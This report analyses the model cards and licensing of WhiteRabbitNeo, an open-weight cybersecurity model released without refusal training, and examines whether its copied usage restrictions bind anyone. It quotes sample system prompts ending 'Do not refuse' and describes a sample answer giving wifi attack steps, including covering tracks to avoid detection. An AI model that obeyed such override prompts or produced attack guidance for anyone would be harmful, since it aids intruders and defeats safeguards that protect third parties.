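# WhiteRabbitNeo: The Model Cards and Usage Restrictions of an Uncensored Cybersecurity Model

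## The WhiteRabbitNeo models and their cards

WhiteRabbitNeo is a series of language models for cybersecurity work, both attacking and defending computer systems. Migel Tissera started the series in December 2023 and published the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He left out the training that makes most chatbots refuse harmful requests. The download pages still list forbidden uses, and these restrictions apply in addition to the license of the model Tissera built on.

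### Some terms

Training a language model adjusts its parameters, a very long list of numbers that store what the model has learned. Companies such as OpenAI keep the parameters of their main models on their own servers, and users send requests to those servers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine. The developer cannot see what people ask a downloaded copy or switch it off.

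Training a capable model from scratch is expensive, so small teams usually take an existing open-weight model, the base model, and train it further on examples from their own field. The base model comes with conditions set by the company behind it, called the base license, which the team has to take into account when it releases the result. WhiteRabbitNeo's base models came first from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and later also from Alibaba. A label such as "13B" in a model's name gives the number of parameters in billions.

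A model card is the page a developer publishes with a model to describe it, set out its terms and explain how to run it. Good cards also cover training data, test results and known risks. On Hugging Face, the card is a text file that the developer can edit at any time, so it may have changed since the model's release.

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Testers and criminals use many of the same techniques and tools. They differ in whether they have permission, which a question typed into a chatbot can't prove.

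### Tissera and Kindo

The early models were largely Tissera's own project. WhiteRabbitNeo's file list for the first model shows two contributors, with his user name next to the latest edit. The sample code on the card loads the model from a home folder called "migel".

Kindo, a company that sells businesses a platform for managing AI models, became involved later. Tiffany Long wrote on David's *WhiteRabbitNeo*, a Product Hunt launch page, that Kindo's founder and chief executive, Ron Williams, became excited about the project when he spoke with Tissera in spring 2024, and that Kindo decided to sponsor it after a handful of conversations.

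In *Kindo, the pioneering AI Access Security Broker (AIASB), has acquired WhiteRabbitNeo*, Williams says that he and Tissera began by discussing a license, and that within a couple of weeks Kindo offered to bring both the project and Tissera into the company. Tissera wrote in the same announcement that Kindo "has acquired WhiteRabbitNeo". He became an adviser and was to continue training the models. SiliconANGLE's *Kindo raises $20.6M to secure enterprise AI management* (2024) dates the news to 15 July 2024. Later coverage went back to calling Kindo a sponsor, or in SecurityWeek's case the primary sponsor, which understates what the two men announced.

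Kindo inherited the list of forbidden uses and kept it on later cards. The list was already on the cards of the 13B and 33B-v1 models, which came out months before Williams and Tissera spoke. The Llama 3 model appeared around the time of the talks, about two months before the announcement.

### The first three generations

| Model | Released | Base license | Contents of the card |
|---|---|---|---|
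| WhiteRabbitNeo-13B-v1 | December 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta) | Forbidden uses, terms of use (a later addition), preview statement, sample code, one full sample conversation |
| WhiteRabbitNeo-33B-v1 | By 12 January 2024 | DeepSeek Coder | As for 13B, plus "Topics Covered"; links to five sample conversations |
| WhiteRabbitNeo-33B-v1.5 | Early 2024 | DeepSeek Coder | As for 33B-v1, with a shorter prompt in the code and no sample conversations |
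| Llama-3-WhiteRabbitNeo-8B-v2.0 | About May 2024 | Llama 3 (Meta) | Forbidden uses, "Topics Covered", preview statement, sample code; very probably terms of use |

The model host Featherless, in *WhiteRabbitNeo 13B v1* (2023), dates the 13B model to 17 December 2023. Its card has changed since. The Hugging Face user TheBloke, who converted other people's models into smaller formats, usually pasted the original card at the bottom of his own page. The commit history of *WhiteRabbitNeo-13B-GGUF* (TheBloke, 2023) dates his copy of this card to 21 December 2023, and the file is still on Hugging Face. It shows that four days after release, the card already had the complete list of forbidden uses, the preview statement, the sample code and the sample conversation, but not the terms of use. The current WhiteRabbitNeo card for the 13B model contains those terms and a banner for the 33B model.

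The 33B model was built on a different base, DeepSeek's programming model DeepSeek Coder. In July 2024 SiliconANGLE was still describing the family as built on Llama 2, which was true only of the first release. TheBloke copied this card too, and the history of *WhiteRabbitNeo-33B-v1-GPTQ* shows uploads on 12 January 2024. The copied card, at the end of TheBloke's page, has the forbidden uses and a new list headed "Topics Covered", but again no terms of use. The forbidden uses were therefore there from the start, or very nearly. The terms, which include the disclaimer of liability, appear on the later WhiteRabbitNeo card for 33B-v1. The file list for that model dates the last edit to about February 2024, so Tissera must have added the terms within a few weeks of the copy, and he probably added them to the 13B card at about the same time.

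The WhiteRabbitNeo card for 33B-v1.5 has hardly any new text. Its sample code still points to the files of 33B-v1, so a reader who copied it unchanged would request the older model. Tissera seems to have made each new card by editing the last one. A smaller related model under the DeepSeek license, 7B-v1.5a, was available by about March 2024, when bartowski uploaded compressed copies as *WhiteRabbitNeo-7B-v1.5a-GGUF*.

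Less evidence is available for the Llama 3 model. The WhiteRabbitNeo file list shows the license tag "llama3" and a card of 8.28 kilobytes, but the card's wording is known only through summaries on other sites. PromptLayer's *Llama-3-WhiteRabbitNeo-8B-v2.0* gives the license as Llama 3 plus a "WhiteRabbitNeo Extension" and repeats the preview statement. Private LLM's *Llama 3 WhiteRabbitNeo 8B v2.0* covers several of the same topics and mentions bans on military use and on fully automated decisions that affect legal rights. All of this matches the WhiteRabbitNeo card for the Llama 3.1 model of August 2024, the nearest relative whose full text is available. Neither summary mentions terms of use, but the Llama 3.1 card and the earlier cards include them, and 8.28 kilobytes is about the length of a card with all these parts.

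### What the cards have in common

Each card has a heading near the top that joins two licenses, for example "DeepSeek Coder Licence + WhiteRabbitNeo Extended Version". The WhiteRabbitNeo extension is a list of eleven forbidden uses below this heading, including breaking the law, military use and harassment. The list is the same on the 13B, 33B and Llama 3.1 cards, whatever the base license. For the first three generations, the short license tags that Hugging Face displays above the cards are "llama2", "deepseek" and "llama3", which don't mention the extension. Someone who chose models by their tags could download one without learning that the extra list exists.

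While the extension prohibits certain uses, the terms of use make users solely responsible for what they do with the model and for the outcomes. Users also agree to cover the makers' losses and legal fees if their use leads to a claim. The makers supply the model "as is", without any warranty, and users bear the risk of damage to computer systems or loss of data. These terms do not require users to have permission before they attack a system.

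The 33B cards include a "Topics Covered" list, absent from the 13B card, with fifteen entries and a line of explanation for each. The entries are familiar kinds of weakness, such as open ports (network entry points that a machine leaves reachable), outdated software, factory-set passwords, injection flaws (where an attacker slips commands into a web form) and buffer overflows. Misconfiguration appears twice. On the Llama 3.1 card, the list ends with an extra entry that reads only "More ..". The list emphasizes finding flaws and doesn't include writing malware, although Long's introduction on Product Hunt offers "malware crafting" as one of the model's uses.

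The cards come closest to describing how the models handle requests that other chatbots refuse in the sample code, which shows how to load the model and chat with it. Each sample begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's first question. On the 13B and 33B-v1 cards, the prompt is a long text about exploring several lines of reasoning, followed by "Always answer without hesitation." For 33B-v1.5, Tissera shortened it to an instruction to answer with code. The Llama 3.1 version, which contains misspellings, calls for detailed answers and ends with "Do not refuse." None of these cards uses the word "uncensored", which Kindo later put at the center of its marketing. Readers have to infer that the models are uncensored from the prompts, or find Tissera's remark on Product Hunt that the model "intentionally" has no safety alignment.

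The sample conversations show more clearly what the models are for. In the one on the 13B card, the user asks how to attack a wifi network. The model's answer gives eight steps with commands for each, from scanning to breaking the password and beyond. The last step is to remove traces "to avoid detection and legal consequences", which an authorized tester would hardly need to do. This is immediately followed by a reminder to do all this only on networks that one has permission to test. Tissera chose this exchange to present the model. The model generated the warning itself, and his terms contain no equivalent. Of the five conversations linked from the 33B-v1 card, four concern security tools or attacks and one concerns ordinary programming.

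On the 13B card, Tissera called the release a "public preview" and said it was also meant "to assess the societal impact of such an AI". This statement of purpose appears again on the later cards with small changes.

### What the cards leave out

The cards omit what training examples Tissera used, where they came from and how many there were. The number for the early models became public only with a later release, when Tissera put it at 100,000 samples of offensive and defensive cybersecurity data in a press statement quoted in TAICO's *WhiteRabbitNeo*. The project published datasets, which according to Long had been downloaded more than 5,000 times, but the cards do not mention them.

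The cards also lack test results. The same press statement gives the "previous generation" a score of 75 on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. That score is some evidence of coding skill, but not of skill at finding or exploiting weaknesses. The cards don't include a refusal rate either, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. This was the obvious thing to measure, since the models' selling point is that they seldom decline. Without it, a buyer comparing them with an ordinary chatbot has to rely on the makers' claims.

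The largest gap in the cards is the risk assessment. They do not discuss who might misuse the models, how much the models would add to what an attacker can already find online, or whether the code they write works. Assessing societal impact was supposed to be a reason for the release, but the cards give no method, date or person in charge for doing so. The 13B card still states this purpose without reporting any findings, and its only channel for feedback on it is an invitation to a Discord server. Small teams that retrain other people's models often publish thin cards, so the thinness alone would not mean much. It matters more here because the makers gave learning about the effects as a purpose of the release, and an open-weight release is hard to take back if those effects prove harmful. Long's count of more than 117,000 downloads includes old versions that the project had since deleted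 from Hugging Face, which did not remove the copies people already had.

### Later models

The series continued under Kindo. Featherless' *Llama 3.1 WhiteRabbitNeo 2 70B* (2024) dates the versions based on Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to 19 August 2024. For V2.5 the project moved to Alibaba's Qwen models and increased the training set from 100,000 samples to 1.7 million, according to *Update to Open Source WhiteRabbitNeo Project Brings Smarter AI to DevSecOps*. Tissera gave V2.5's HumanEval score as 85.36. Vann (2025) announced V3 on 15 May 2025 in *Introducing WhiteRabbitNeo V3*, which gives details of a kind missing from the early cards. V3 has 7 billion parameters, is based on Qwen 2.5 Coder, and was trained on over a million question-and-answer pairs. It solved only 5 percent of the tasks in Cybench, a test made of hacking competition problems, but Vann put it level with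 or above much larger models such as Llama 3 70B. V3 kept the license extension when the base model changed, and its WhiteRabbitNeo card is headed "Apache-2.0 + WhiteRabbitNeo Extended Version". Apache 2.0 is a permissive software license. Kindo has since renamed the series Deep Hat. Kindo's *Deep Hat v2* presents a 30-billion-parameter model that is now proprietary, while the original open project "remains available for reference".

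## The eleven usage restrictions and where they come from

Most of the forbidden uses on the WhiteRabbitNeo cards concern harms any AI model might cause people, such as discrimination and harassment. None is specific to hacking. Tissera almost certainly copied the list from DeepSeek, which had adapted it from an image generator's license.

### What the list forbids

The eleven items on WhiteRabbitNeo's card for the 13B model cover eight subjects. Users agree not to use the model, or anything derived from it, for:

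- Lawbreaking and violating other people's rights: breaking any national or international law or regulation that applies, or infringing a third party's lawful rights and interests.
- Military use "in any way".
- Exploiting or harming minors, or trying to.
- Falsehood and inappropriate content (two items): producing or spreading provably false material in order to harm others, and producing or spreading "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements".
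- Personal data: producing or spreading information that identifies people, without due authorization or for unreasonable use.
- Harassment, including defamation and disparagement.
- Automated legal decisions: letting the model decide alone where the result damages someone's legal rights or creates or changes a binding obligation.
- Discrimination and manipulation (three items): treating people badly because of their social behavior or personality, discriminating on legally protected grounds, and exploiting the weaknesses of a group, such as its age or mental condition, to distort someone's behavior in a way likely to cause harm.

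The restrictions set different conditions for a breach. False content is a breach only if the user intends to harm someone, while discrimination is a breach even if unintended. Military use is banned unconditionally. The restriction on "inappropriate content" is the vaguest, since its meaning depends on the regulations that apply to the user.

### The match with DeepSeek's license

The eleven restrictions match Attachment A of DeepSeek's license (DeepSeek, 2023), version 1.0, dated 23 October 2023, word for word and in the same order, including the introductory sentence. Only the heading differs. It is "Use Restrictions" in DeepSeek's license and "Usage Restrictions" on the cards, which WhiteRabbitNeo later expanded to "WhiteRabbitNeo Extension to Llama-3.1 Licence: Usage Restrictions".

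DeepSeek's text is about two months older than the first WhiteRabbitNeo card. The cards also retain its capitalized terms "Model" and "Derivatives of the Model", but without the definitions that such capitals signal in a contract. DeepSeek's license defines both terms, and its "Derivatives" include a separate model trained on the first one's output to perform similarly.

The list first appeared on the card for the Llama-based 13B model, even though that card doesn't mention DeepSeek. Tissera may already have been working on the 33B model, which followed within four weeks. The "extended version" of the DeepSeek Coder license on the 33B-v1 card adds no forbidden uses. The base license already had every item and required Tissera to pass them on.

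This assumes that DeepSeek Coder came with version 1.0 of the license. The evidence for that is indirect but good. According to DeepSeek's card for the 33B model, use is subject to a "Model License" in a separate file. The license file in DeepSeek's repository is 13.8 kilobytes, about the length of version 1.0. The copy of version 1.0 in a public license database links to DeepSeek V3, a model from the end of 2024, but the date on the text shows that DeepSeek wrote it for something earlier.

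DeepSeek has since released at least one major model, R1, without the list. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) note in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* that DeepSeek's V3 had use restrictions, but R1 was released under the MIT license, which has none. The extension on WhiteRabbitNeo's V3 card still opens with DeepSeek's lawbreaking clause.

### The OpenRAIL licenses

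DeepSeek had copied most of the list too. Its license is one of the Open Responsible AI Licenses (OpenRAIL), which let anyone use, change and pass on a model free of charge as long as a list of forbidden uses stays attached to it. The family goes back to BigScience, a research collaboration that released the multilingual language model BLOOM under such a license in 2022. BigScience (2022) then adapted the text for other people's models as OpenRAIL-M, dated 18 August 2022. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the license for the image generator Stable Diffusion, is dated four days later. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a post by some of the people behind these licenses, both texts are adaptations of the BLOOM license.

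DeepSeek's license is closer to the Stable Diffusion license than to BigScience's. Its preamble opens with a sentence about how widely people are adopting generative models, which nearly matches one in the Stable Diffusion license but omits the mention of artists. BigScience's preamble has no such sentence.

BigScience's list has thirteen items, and four of them are missing from DeepSeek's:

- publishing machine-made content without labeling it as such;
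- impersonating people without their consent;
- giving medical advice or interpreting medical results;
- producing information for use in justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum.

The first two were already absent from the Stable Diffusion license, so if DeepSeek worked from that text, it removed only the medical and law enforcement items. It added the bans on military use and inappropriate content, and rewrote two other items. DeepSeek added the words about third-party rights to the lawbreaking clause. In the personal data clause, it replaced the test of whether information "can be used to harm an individual" with the one about authorization and unreasonable use. The other seven items are identical in all three licenses.

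DeepSeek gives no reason for these changes in its preamble. Some probably reflect Chinese legal drafting, since the license is governed by Chinese law and "lawful rights and interests" is a stock phrase in English translations of Chinese statutes. The military ban is unusually broad. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) sorted 77 clauses from seven AI licenses by subject, and their military categories cover weapons, including nuclear ones, and surveillance. DeepSeek's phrase "in any way" also covers uses such as running a barracks' payroll or antivirus software on a navy laptop.

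Copying such a list is common. In their later work, McDuff and colleagues found nearly identical language in some of the licenses they compared. For the 2024 study, they interviewed four developers who had released models or software under such licenses, and one said that licensing was "not our expertise" and would have taken resources the team didn't have. A small project like Tissera's was probably in the same position. Borrowing a list takes little effort, but the list covers the risks its original writers had in mind, which were those of text and image generators.

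### No clause on malware or permission

No item mentions malware, breaking into computers or permission to test a system. The words "vulnerabilities" and "authorization", which a security professional would look for, do appear, but they refer to people's vulnerabilities, such as age, and to authorization for handling personal data.

BigCode, a research collaboration organized by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, had already written an OpenRAIL license for models that generate code. OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* dates the license to 4 May 2023. Its item (c) forbids using the model to "generate and/or disseminate malware", or any other content meant to harm electronic systems.

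The clause is older than that license. BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* (2022), an interim version, is dated 22 December 2022, and the list of changes in BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* already includes the ban on malware. DeepSeek could therefore have adopted the clause ten months later for DeepSeek Coder, which is also a code model, and Tissera could have done so a year later. BigCode allows anyone to reuse or modify the text of its 2023 license.

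It is unclear whether Tissera knew of the malware clause, but copying DeepSeek's whole list is enough to explain why it is missing. The clause would also have conflicted with advertising the product for writing malware. The omission was not unusual at the time, since few of the seven licenses in the 2024 comparison had a malware clause. Demand for one seems to have grown since. From March 2024 McDuff and colleagues ran an online tool for building licenses from ready-made clauses, and the malware ban was among the most popular clauses in the 308 licenses people made with it. That ranking is at best a rough guide to demand, because the tool made ten of its 25 clauses compulsory.

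The following table leaves out the items on which the lists are the same or very close.

| Subject | WhiteRabbitNeo and DeepSeek | CompVis | BigScience | BigCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | No clause | No clause | No clause | Banned |
| Military use | Banned "in any way" | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Third-party rights | Banned to infringe them | No clause | No clause | No clause |
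| Inappropriate content | Banned | No clause | No clause | No clause |
| Personal data | Banned without due authorization or for unreasonable use | Banned if the data can be used to harm someone | Same as CompVis | Banned if the purpose is to harm others |
| Impersonation | No clause | No clause | Banned without consent | Banned for purposes of deception |
| Unlabeled machine-made content | No clause | No clause | Banned in any context | Banned in public contexts |
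| Automated legal decisions | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned unless labeled as machine-made |
| Medical advice | No clause | Banned | Banned | Banned as a substitute for professional advice |
| Justice and law enforcement | No clause | Banned | Banned | Banned for fully automated decisions |

Like WhiteRabbitNeo's list, BigCode's license has no clause on intrusion or on permission to test. Someone who uses a model to guess a password and read another person's mail has made no malware and may have damaged nothing, so whether either list prohibits this depends on its lawbreaking clause.

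### Hard cases

The clause against breaking the law accounts for nearly all of the restriction on hacking. The cases below apply only the extension, though Meta's acceptable use policies set further rules for the models built on Llama.

If a company hires a tester to attack its network, the attack is normally legal because the owner has agreed to it. The lawbreaking clause therefore doesn't prohibit it, and no other item does either. The wording about third-party rights can still matter in some cases, for example if the client's website shares a server with other firms and the attack takes all of them offline, because the client's permission doesn't cover those firms.

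Without the target's permission, the same commands are a crime in most countries, and the lawbreaking clause forbids them. The wifi attack in the 13B card's sample conversation could be legal or illegal, depending on whose network it is. The extension sets no standard of its own, such as written permission or an agreed list of targets. It relies on the law that applies to the user, and those laws differ. This is a known weakness of such clauses. BigCode notes in explaining its own license that some countries may have no laws against some of the uses on its list, while the contractual restrictions are the same everywhere. The WhiteRabbitNeo extension has no such fixed rule for hacking. The third-party clause helps a little, but "lawful rights" also depend on each country's law.

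The clause on lawbreaking also governs a researcher who has the model write malware to study on an isolated machine in their own laboratory. The work is allowed wherever it is legal. Some countries restrict making or possessing attack tools, usually depending on what the maker intends. BigCode's clause covers generating malware as well as spreading it, but BigCode follows the definition of malware from NIST, the US standards agency, which includes an intent to harm. That clause therefore probably wouldn't prohibit the research either.

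BigCode's clause would matter for someone who writes ransomware intending to use it, in a country where writing it is not yet an offense. BigCode's license forbids writing it with that intent, while WhiteRabbitNeo's list may not apply until the attack. The clause could also affect model developers, because its example of a forbidden use is training a BigCode model further on known malicious code so that it can produce malware automatically. A maker of hacking models could come close to that, depending on the training data.

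A military team that uses the models to defend its own network breaks the license, even though the work is legal and the owner has approved it, because the military clause makes no exception for defense. Whether the clause also covers a civilian contractor on an army base is unclear, as neither DeepSeek nor Tissera defined "military use". The RAIL Initiative advises asking the licensor for an individual exemption when a restricted use seems harmless, but the WhiteRabbitNeo cards describe no such procedure. A police unit can use the models for the same job because DeepSeek's list has no law enforcement item. This is a strange result for a security tool, and it seems unlikely that anyone chose it with WhiteRabbitNeo in mind. The clause shuts out defenders who respect licenses and does little to stop a hostile army, which is unlikely to comply with them.

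In a phishing exercise, a company sends its staff fake emails to see who clicks on the link. The clause on falsehood allows this because the emails, though false, are meant to train people rather than harm them. A criminal who sends the same email to steal passwords breaks both this clause and the lawbreaking clause, so phishing is one of the few attacks that more than one clause clearly covers. The exercise would be harder to defend under the older lists. An email in the name of the company's finance director could break BigScience's rule against impersonation unless the director had agreed, and BigScience's labeling rule would require a notice that a machine wrote it, which would spoil the test. BigCode's ban on impersonating people "for purposes of deception" has no exception for consent.

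The last case is a test with the owner's permission that turns up customer records. The personal data clause covers only generating or disseminating personal data, so finding the records with a command from the model is probably no breach. If the tester pastes the records into the model and has it write a summary with names, the output contains personal data and requires "due authorization". The client has agreed to the test, but the customers have not, and the clause does not specify whose agreement counts. Even with authorization, the use must be reasonable. A report that gives the number of exposed records and blacks out the names would comply whether or not the customers' agreement is needed. Under BigScience's wording, the client's permission would make no difference, because that clause depends only on whether the data could be used to harm someone.

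## How the restrictions combine with the base licenses, and whether they bind users

Users of a WhiteRabbitNeo model have to follow both the extension and the base license. Meta's terms ban malware and the extension does not, so the ban applies to the Llama-based models but not to those built on DeepSeek Coder and Qwen. It is doubtful whether any of these terms would hold up in court, especially against people who got a model from someone else's page.

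### DeepSeek's license

Tissera had to put the eleven restrictions on the 33B cards. Paragraph 4(a) of DeepSeek's license, a flow-down clause, requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include the same restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in the agreement covering it. Offering the model through a website counts as distribution, so the requirement also applied to the project's web app, where people could chat with a 33B model.

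Paragraph 4(e) of the license allows someone who modifies the model to add their own terms, as long as the original restrictions stay. Tissera could have used it to ban malware or to require the target's permission before an attack, but he added only the terms of use.

He seems not to have met all of DeepSeek's conditions. Paragraph 4(b) requires that recipients get a copy of the license, but the file list for WhiteRabbitNeo 33B-v1 shows no license file, and the card only names the license in its heading. The requirement to pass the restrictions on to later users is in the license but not in the list of restrictions, so people who read only the card won't learn of it. At least one uploader kept the restrictions from the WhiteRabbitNeo card anyway, in a compressed copy of 33B-v1.5.

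### Meta's acceptable use policies

Meta lists forbidden uses in a separate acceptable use policy, which the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) makes part of the license. Anyone who distributes Llama 2 or a model derived from it must include a copy of the license. The Llama 3 license, which Meta prints on the model's download page, works the same way. It also requires the name of any model made from Llama 3 to begin with "Llama 3", which explains the prefix in Llama-3-WhiteRabbitNeo-8B-v2.0.

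Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans creating malicious code, malware or computer viruses, helping others create them, or doing anything else that could disable, overburden or impair a website or computer system. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* and its *Use Policy* for Llama 3.1 repeat this ban word for word.

The offer of "malware crafting" on David's Product Hunt page looks like a plain breach of this clause, but there is a defense. The clause is one of several examples under the heading "Violate the law or others' rights", so it may cover only code that does one of those things. A tester who writes an exploit for a client does neither. The word "malicious" also suggests bad intent. Long described the demonstration on the same page as a "permitted" attack exercise, and Andy Manoske, Kindo's vice president of product, told SecurityWeek that the model is meant to let security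 teams find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

This defense works better for testing than for the advertising. The clause has no exception for research or for the owner's permission, and its last part describes most working exploits. Users also agree not to "allow others to use" Llama for forbidden purposes. Manoske acknowledged that adversaries can use WhiteRabbitNeo as well as defenders can, and a system prompt that ends with "Do not refuse" does nothing to stop them. A penetration test authorized by the system's owner probably complies with Meta's policy if it uses a Llama-based model, but an unqualified offer to craft malware probably does not. However, the Product Hunt page advertised the whole series, and the policy applies only to the models built on Llama.

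Kindo could have asked Meta for permission, since Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites organizations to write in if their planned use is prohibited or unclear. The model cards mention no such permission.

The bigger problem may be a less prominent clause in both policies that requires licensees to tell end users about an AI system's known dangers. Kindo has said publicly that attackers can use the model, but the Llama-based cards do not discuss this.

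Meta's military clause is narrower than the extension's. It appears under a heading about activities that risk death or bodily harm, so a military team that defends its own network with a Llama-based model could argue that the clause doesn't apply because nobody is in danger. That argument fails under the extension on the same card.

Meta has since tightened its rules on uncensored models. Its *Use Policy* for Llama 3.2 forbids intentionally removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures", and Meta kept this clause for Llama 4. Tissera used Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, whose policies do not contain the clause. He would find it harder to defend an uncensored model based on a newer Llama.

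The cards make Meta's policy easy to miss. The makers of Bode, another model based on Llama 2, republished the whole policy under their own model's name. WhiteRabbitNeo's card for the 13B model only names Meta's license, then gives DeepSeek's list of forbidden uses. A reader could easily assume that list is complete and conclude that there is no rule on malware. The file list for WhiteRabbitNeo's Llama 3 model also appears to lack the copy of the license and the notice file that Meta requires.

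### What the copied list lost

In DeepSeek's license, the list of restrictions is an attachment that depends on clauses in the main text. Readers of the 33B cards can still find those clauses in the base license. The base license for the Llama-based cards is Meta's, and its clauses support Meta's own terms but not the extension.

| Text | Malware clause | What a redistributor must pass on | Response to a forbidden use | Governing law |
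|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek license | No | The license and its use restrictions | DeepSeek may restrict use | China |
| Llama 2 and 3 licenses | Yes, in the policy | Meta's license, which includes the policy | Meta may end the license, and the user must delete the model | California |
| Apache 2.0 | No | The license | None | None named |
| WhiteRabbitNeo extension | No | Nothing | None | None named |

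The 13B card doesn't define "Derivatives of the Model," so it is unclear whether its eleven restrictions would apply to a new model trained on the 13B model's answers about hacking. Under DeepSeek's definition, the new model would be a derivative and the restrictions would apply. Meta's license bans such training unless the new model is also based on Llama 2, and it doesn't specify whether the restrictions apply in that case.

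Without a flow-down clause, people who re-upload a Llama-based model have no written duty to keep the extension. For example, redponike's compressed copy, *Llama-3-WhiteRabbitNeo-8B-v2.0-GGUF*, has a model card with a single line linking to the original, no license tag and no restrictions. Leaving out Meta's license seems to breach Meta's terms, but no term requires the copy to include the extension.

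The extension also specifies no consequence for a breach. DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", which is weaker than it sounds for a model that people run themselves, but gives DeepSeek a basis for demanding that a user stop. Tissera reserved no such right for the Llama-based models. He also didn't choose a governing law or a court, so a judge hearing a dispute over the extension would first have to work out which country's law applied.

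### Adding restrictions to Apache 2.0

The WhiteRabbitNeo V3 card adds eleven forbidden uses to the Apache 2.0 license, which has none. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that such additions conflict with the license. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, does not require users to accept anything, and sets out all the conditions for redistribution. They argue that this leaves no room for use restrictions and that the license often overrides them.

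Apache 2.0 lets people who modify a work release their version under additional or different terms. Kindo could therefore have written a separate license for V3 that forbade certain uses, while still following Apache 2.0 for the Qwen material in it. Instead, the card lists "Apache-2.0" plus the extension, as if the two were compatible. A defense contractor could point to the Apache grant, which permits military use, and Kindo could reply that the specific ban limits the general grant. Courts often interpret unclear standard terms against the party that wrote them, which would favor the contractor.

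With the extension, V3 is not open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative's standard definition rules out licenses that discriminate against fields of endeavor, as a ban on military use does. The DeepSeek and Llama licenses fail for the same reason. "Open-weight" is the accurate term, and Vann used it when announcing V3, but Kindo's page for Deep Hat describes WhiteRabbitNeo as "an open source security model". The DeepHat V1 card, which followed the change of name, keeps the awkward combination of an open-source license and added restrictions, listing its license as "Apache-2.0 + DeepHat Extended Version".

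### The terms of use

The terms of use make the user solely responsible, but this affects only claims between the user and the makers. If an attacker uses the model to help shut down a hospital's network, the hospital can still sue the makers because it never agreed to the terms. Whether it would win depends on ordinary liability law.

The indemnity, the user's promise to cover the makers' costs, is meant for this situation. It is worth little against the hospital's attacker, because the makers would have to find that person, who might not be able to pay. It is a greater risk for a security firm with a known address and insurance. The firm would have to cover claims that arise even "indirectly" from its use, and the text contains no exception for the makers' own mistakes. The Llama licenses also require Tissera to cover Meta against outside claims over his use or distribution of its models,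 so the cost of a claim could pass from Meta to Tissera and on to the user.

The warranty disclaimer is ordinary for free software, and DeepSeek and Meta have similar ones. It still matters here because a tester whose client loses a server to a faulty command can't recover the cost from the makers.

The terms end by making the disclaimer part of the agreement between the user and the creators, "superseding any prior agreements between you and the creators" about use of the model. This cannot cancel the base license, which is an agreement with Meta or DeepSeek, because neither company agreed to the card. Even if "creators" included those companies, Tissera has no power to give up their rights. His own permission to distribute the models also depends on the base license, and DeepSeek allows extra terms only if its restrictions remain. If the sentence did cancel the base license, the user would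 lose permission to use the base model.

The sentence could at most replace Tissera's own earlier terms. The forbidden uses were on the first cards before the terms of use, so someone who downloaded the 13B model in December 2023 might argue that the later disclaimer replaced the list. That argument is weak because Tissera kept both on the same card, and the disclaimer's wording makes it only one part of the agreement.

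### Copyright and consent

A software license normally gets its force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is illegal, and the license gives permission on certain conditions. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that this works for AI models, because US copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights, or parameters. Copyright requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the individual weights. Copyright also excludes functional things such as procedures and methods of operation.

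Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled programs, which copyright protects even though they are also long strings of numbers that people can't read. A compiler, they argue, translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Their argument is persuasive, but as Chae and colleagues note, there is no settled precedent. If the argument is right, it applies to both Meta's original model and Tissera's further training, and people would not need permission to copy either.

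The makers would then have to rely on contract law, which requires users to agree to the terms. US courts generally enforce terms that a user accepts with a click but are reluctant to enforce terms that a site merely posts. Meta requires visitors to its Llama 3 page to log in and agree to share their contact details before they can download anything. The WhiteRabbitNeo cards rely on the words "By accessing and using" to establish agreement. The Hugging Face page for the 13B model supplies one-line commands that download the model, so someone who gets such a command from a colleague may never open the card. Kindo would have a better case against a user who read the card, because the restrictions appear in full near the top rather than behind a link.

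A claim under a valid contract can still fail, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would in effect create a private copyright. Courts disagree about how far this goes. Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms have a better chance than bans on building competing models, since they aim to prevent harm rather than copying. One of their examples is a ban on creating malicious code, which Meta's terms include but the WhiteRabbitNeo extension does not.

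### Copies without the terms

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads redponike's copy without ever seeing the original card has not agreed to that card's terms.

Use restrictions are often lost when a model is reused. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) traced licenses from models to the applications that use them. Applications kept AI-specific licenses with use restrictions in only 0.4 percent of cases, compared with 91.9 percent for permissive licenses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that licenses tend to become more permissive as developers build one model on another. One of its examples is Google's Gemma, whose terms require anyone who redistributes the model to include a copy of the agreement. These studies compare license labels, and a developer may keep the terms somewhere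 else, so a changed label doesn't prove a breach. Still, the 0.4 percent figure is so low that a clause requiring developers to pass the restrictions on can't have much effect by itself.

*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises rights holders who need users to comply to use contracts or gated access in addition to labels. Gated access like Meta's would have given Tissera a record of who accepted the terms, but it would not have bound people who got the model elsewhere.

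### Who could sue

Tissera or Kindo could try to enforce the extension, and Meta or DeepSeek could try to enforce their own licenses. The victim of an attack would have to rely on other law. Any of the makers would struggle to show a financial loss, since they gave the model away. A court could order a known user to stop, but the order would not affect other people's copies. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta tried to recall Llama in 2023 by sending copyright takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies, but gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

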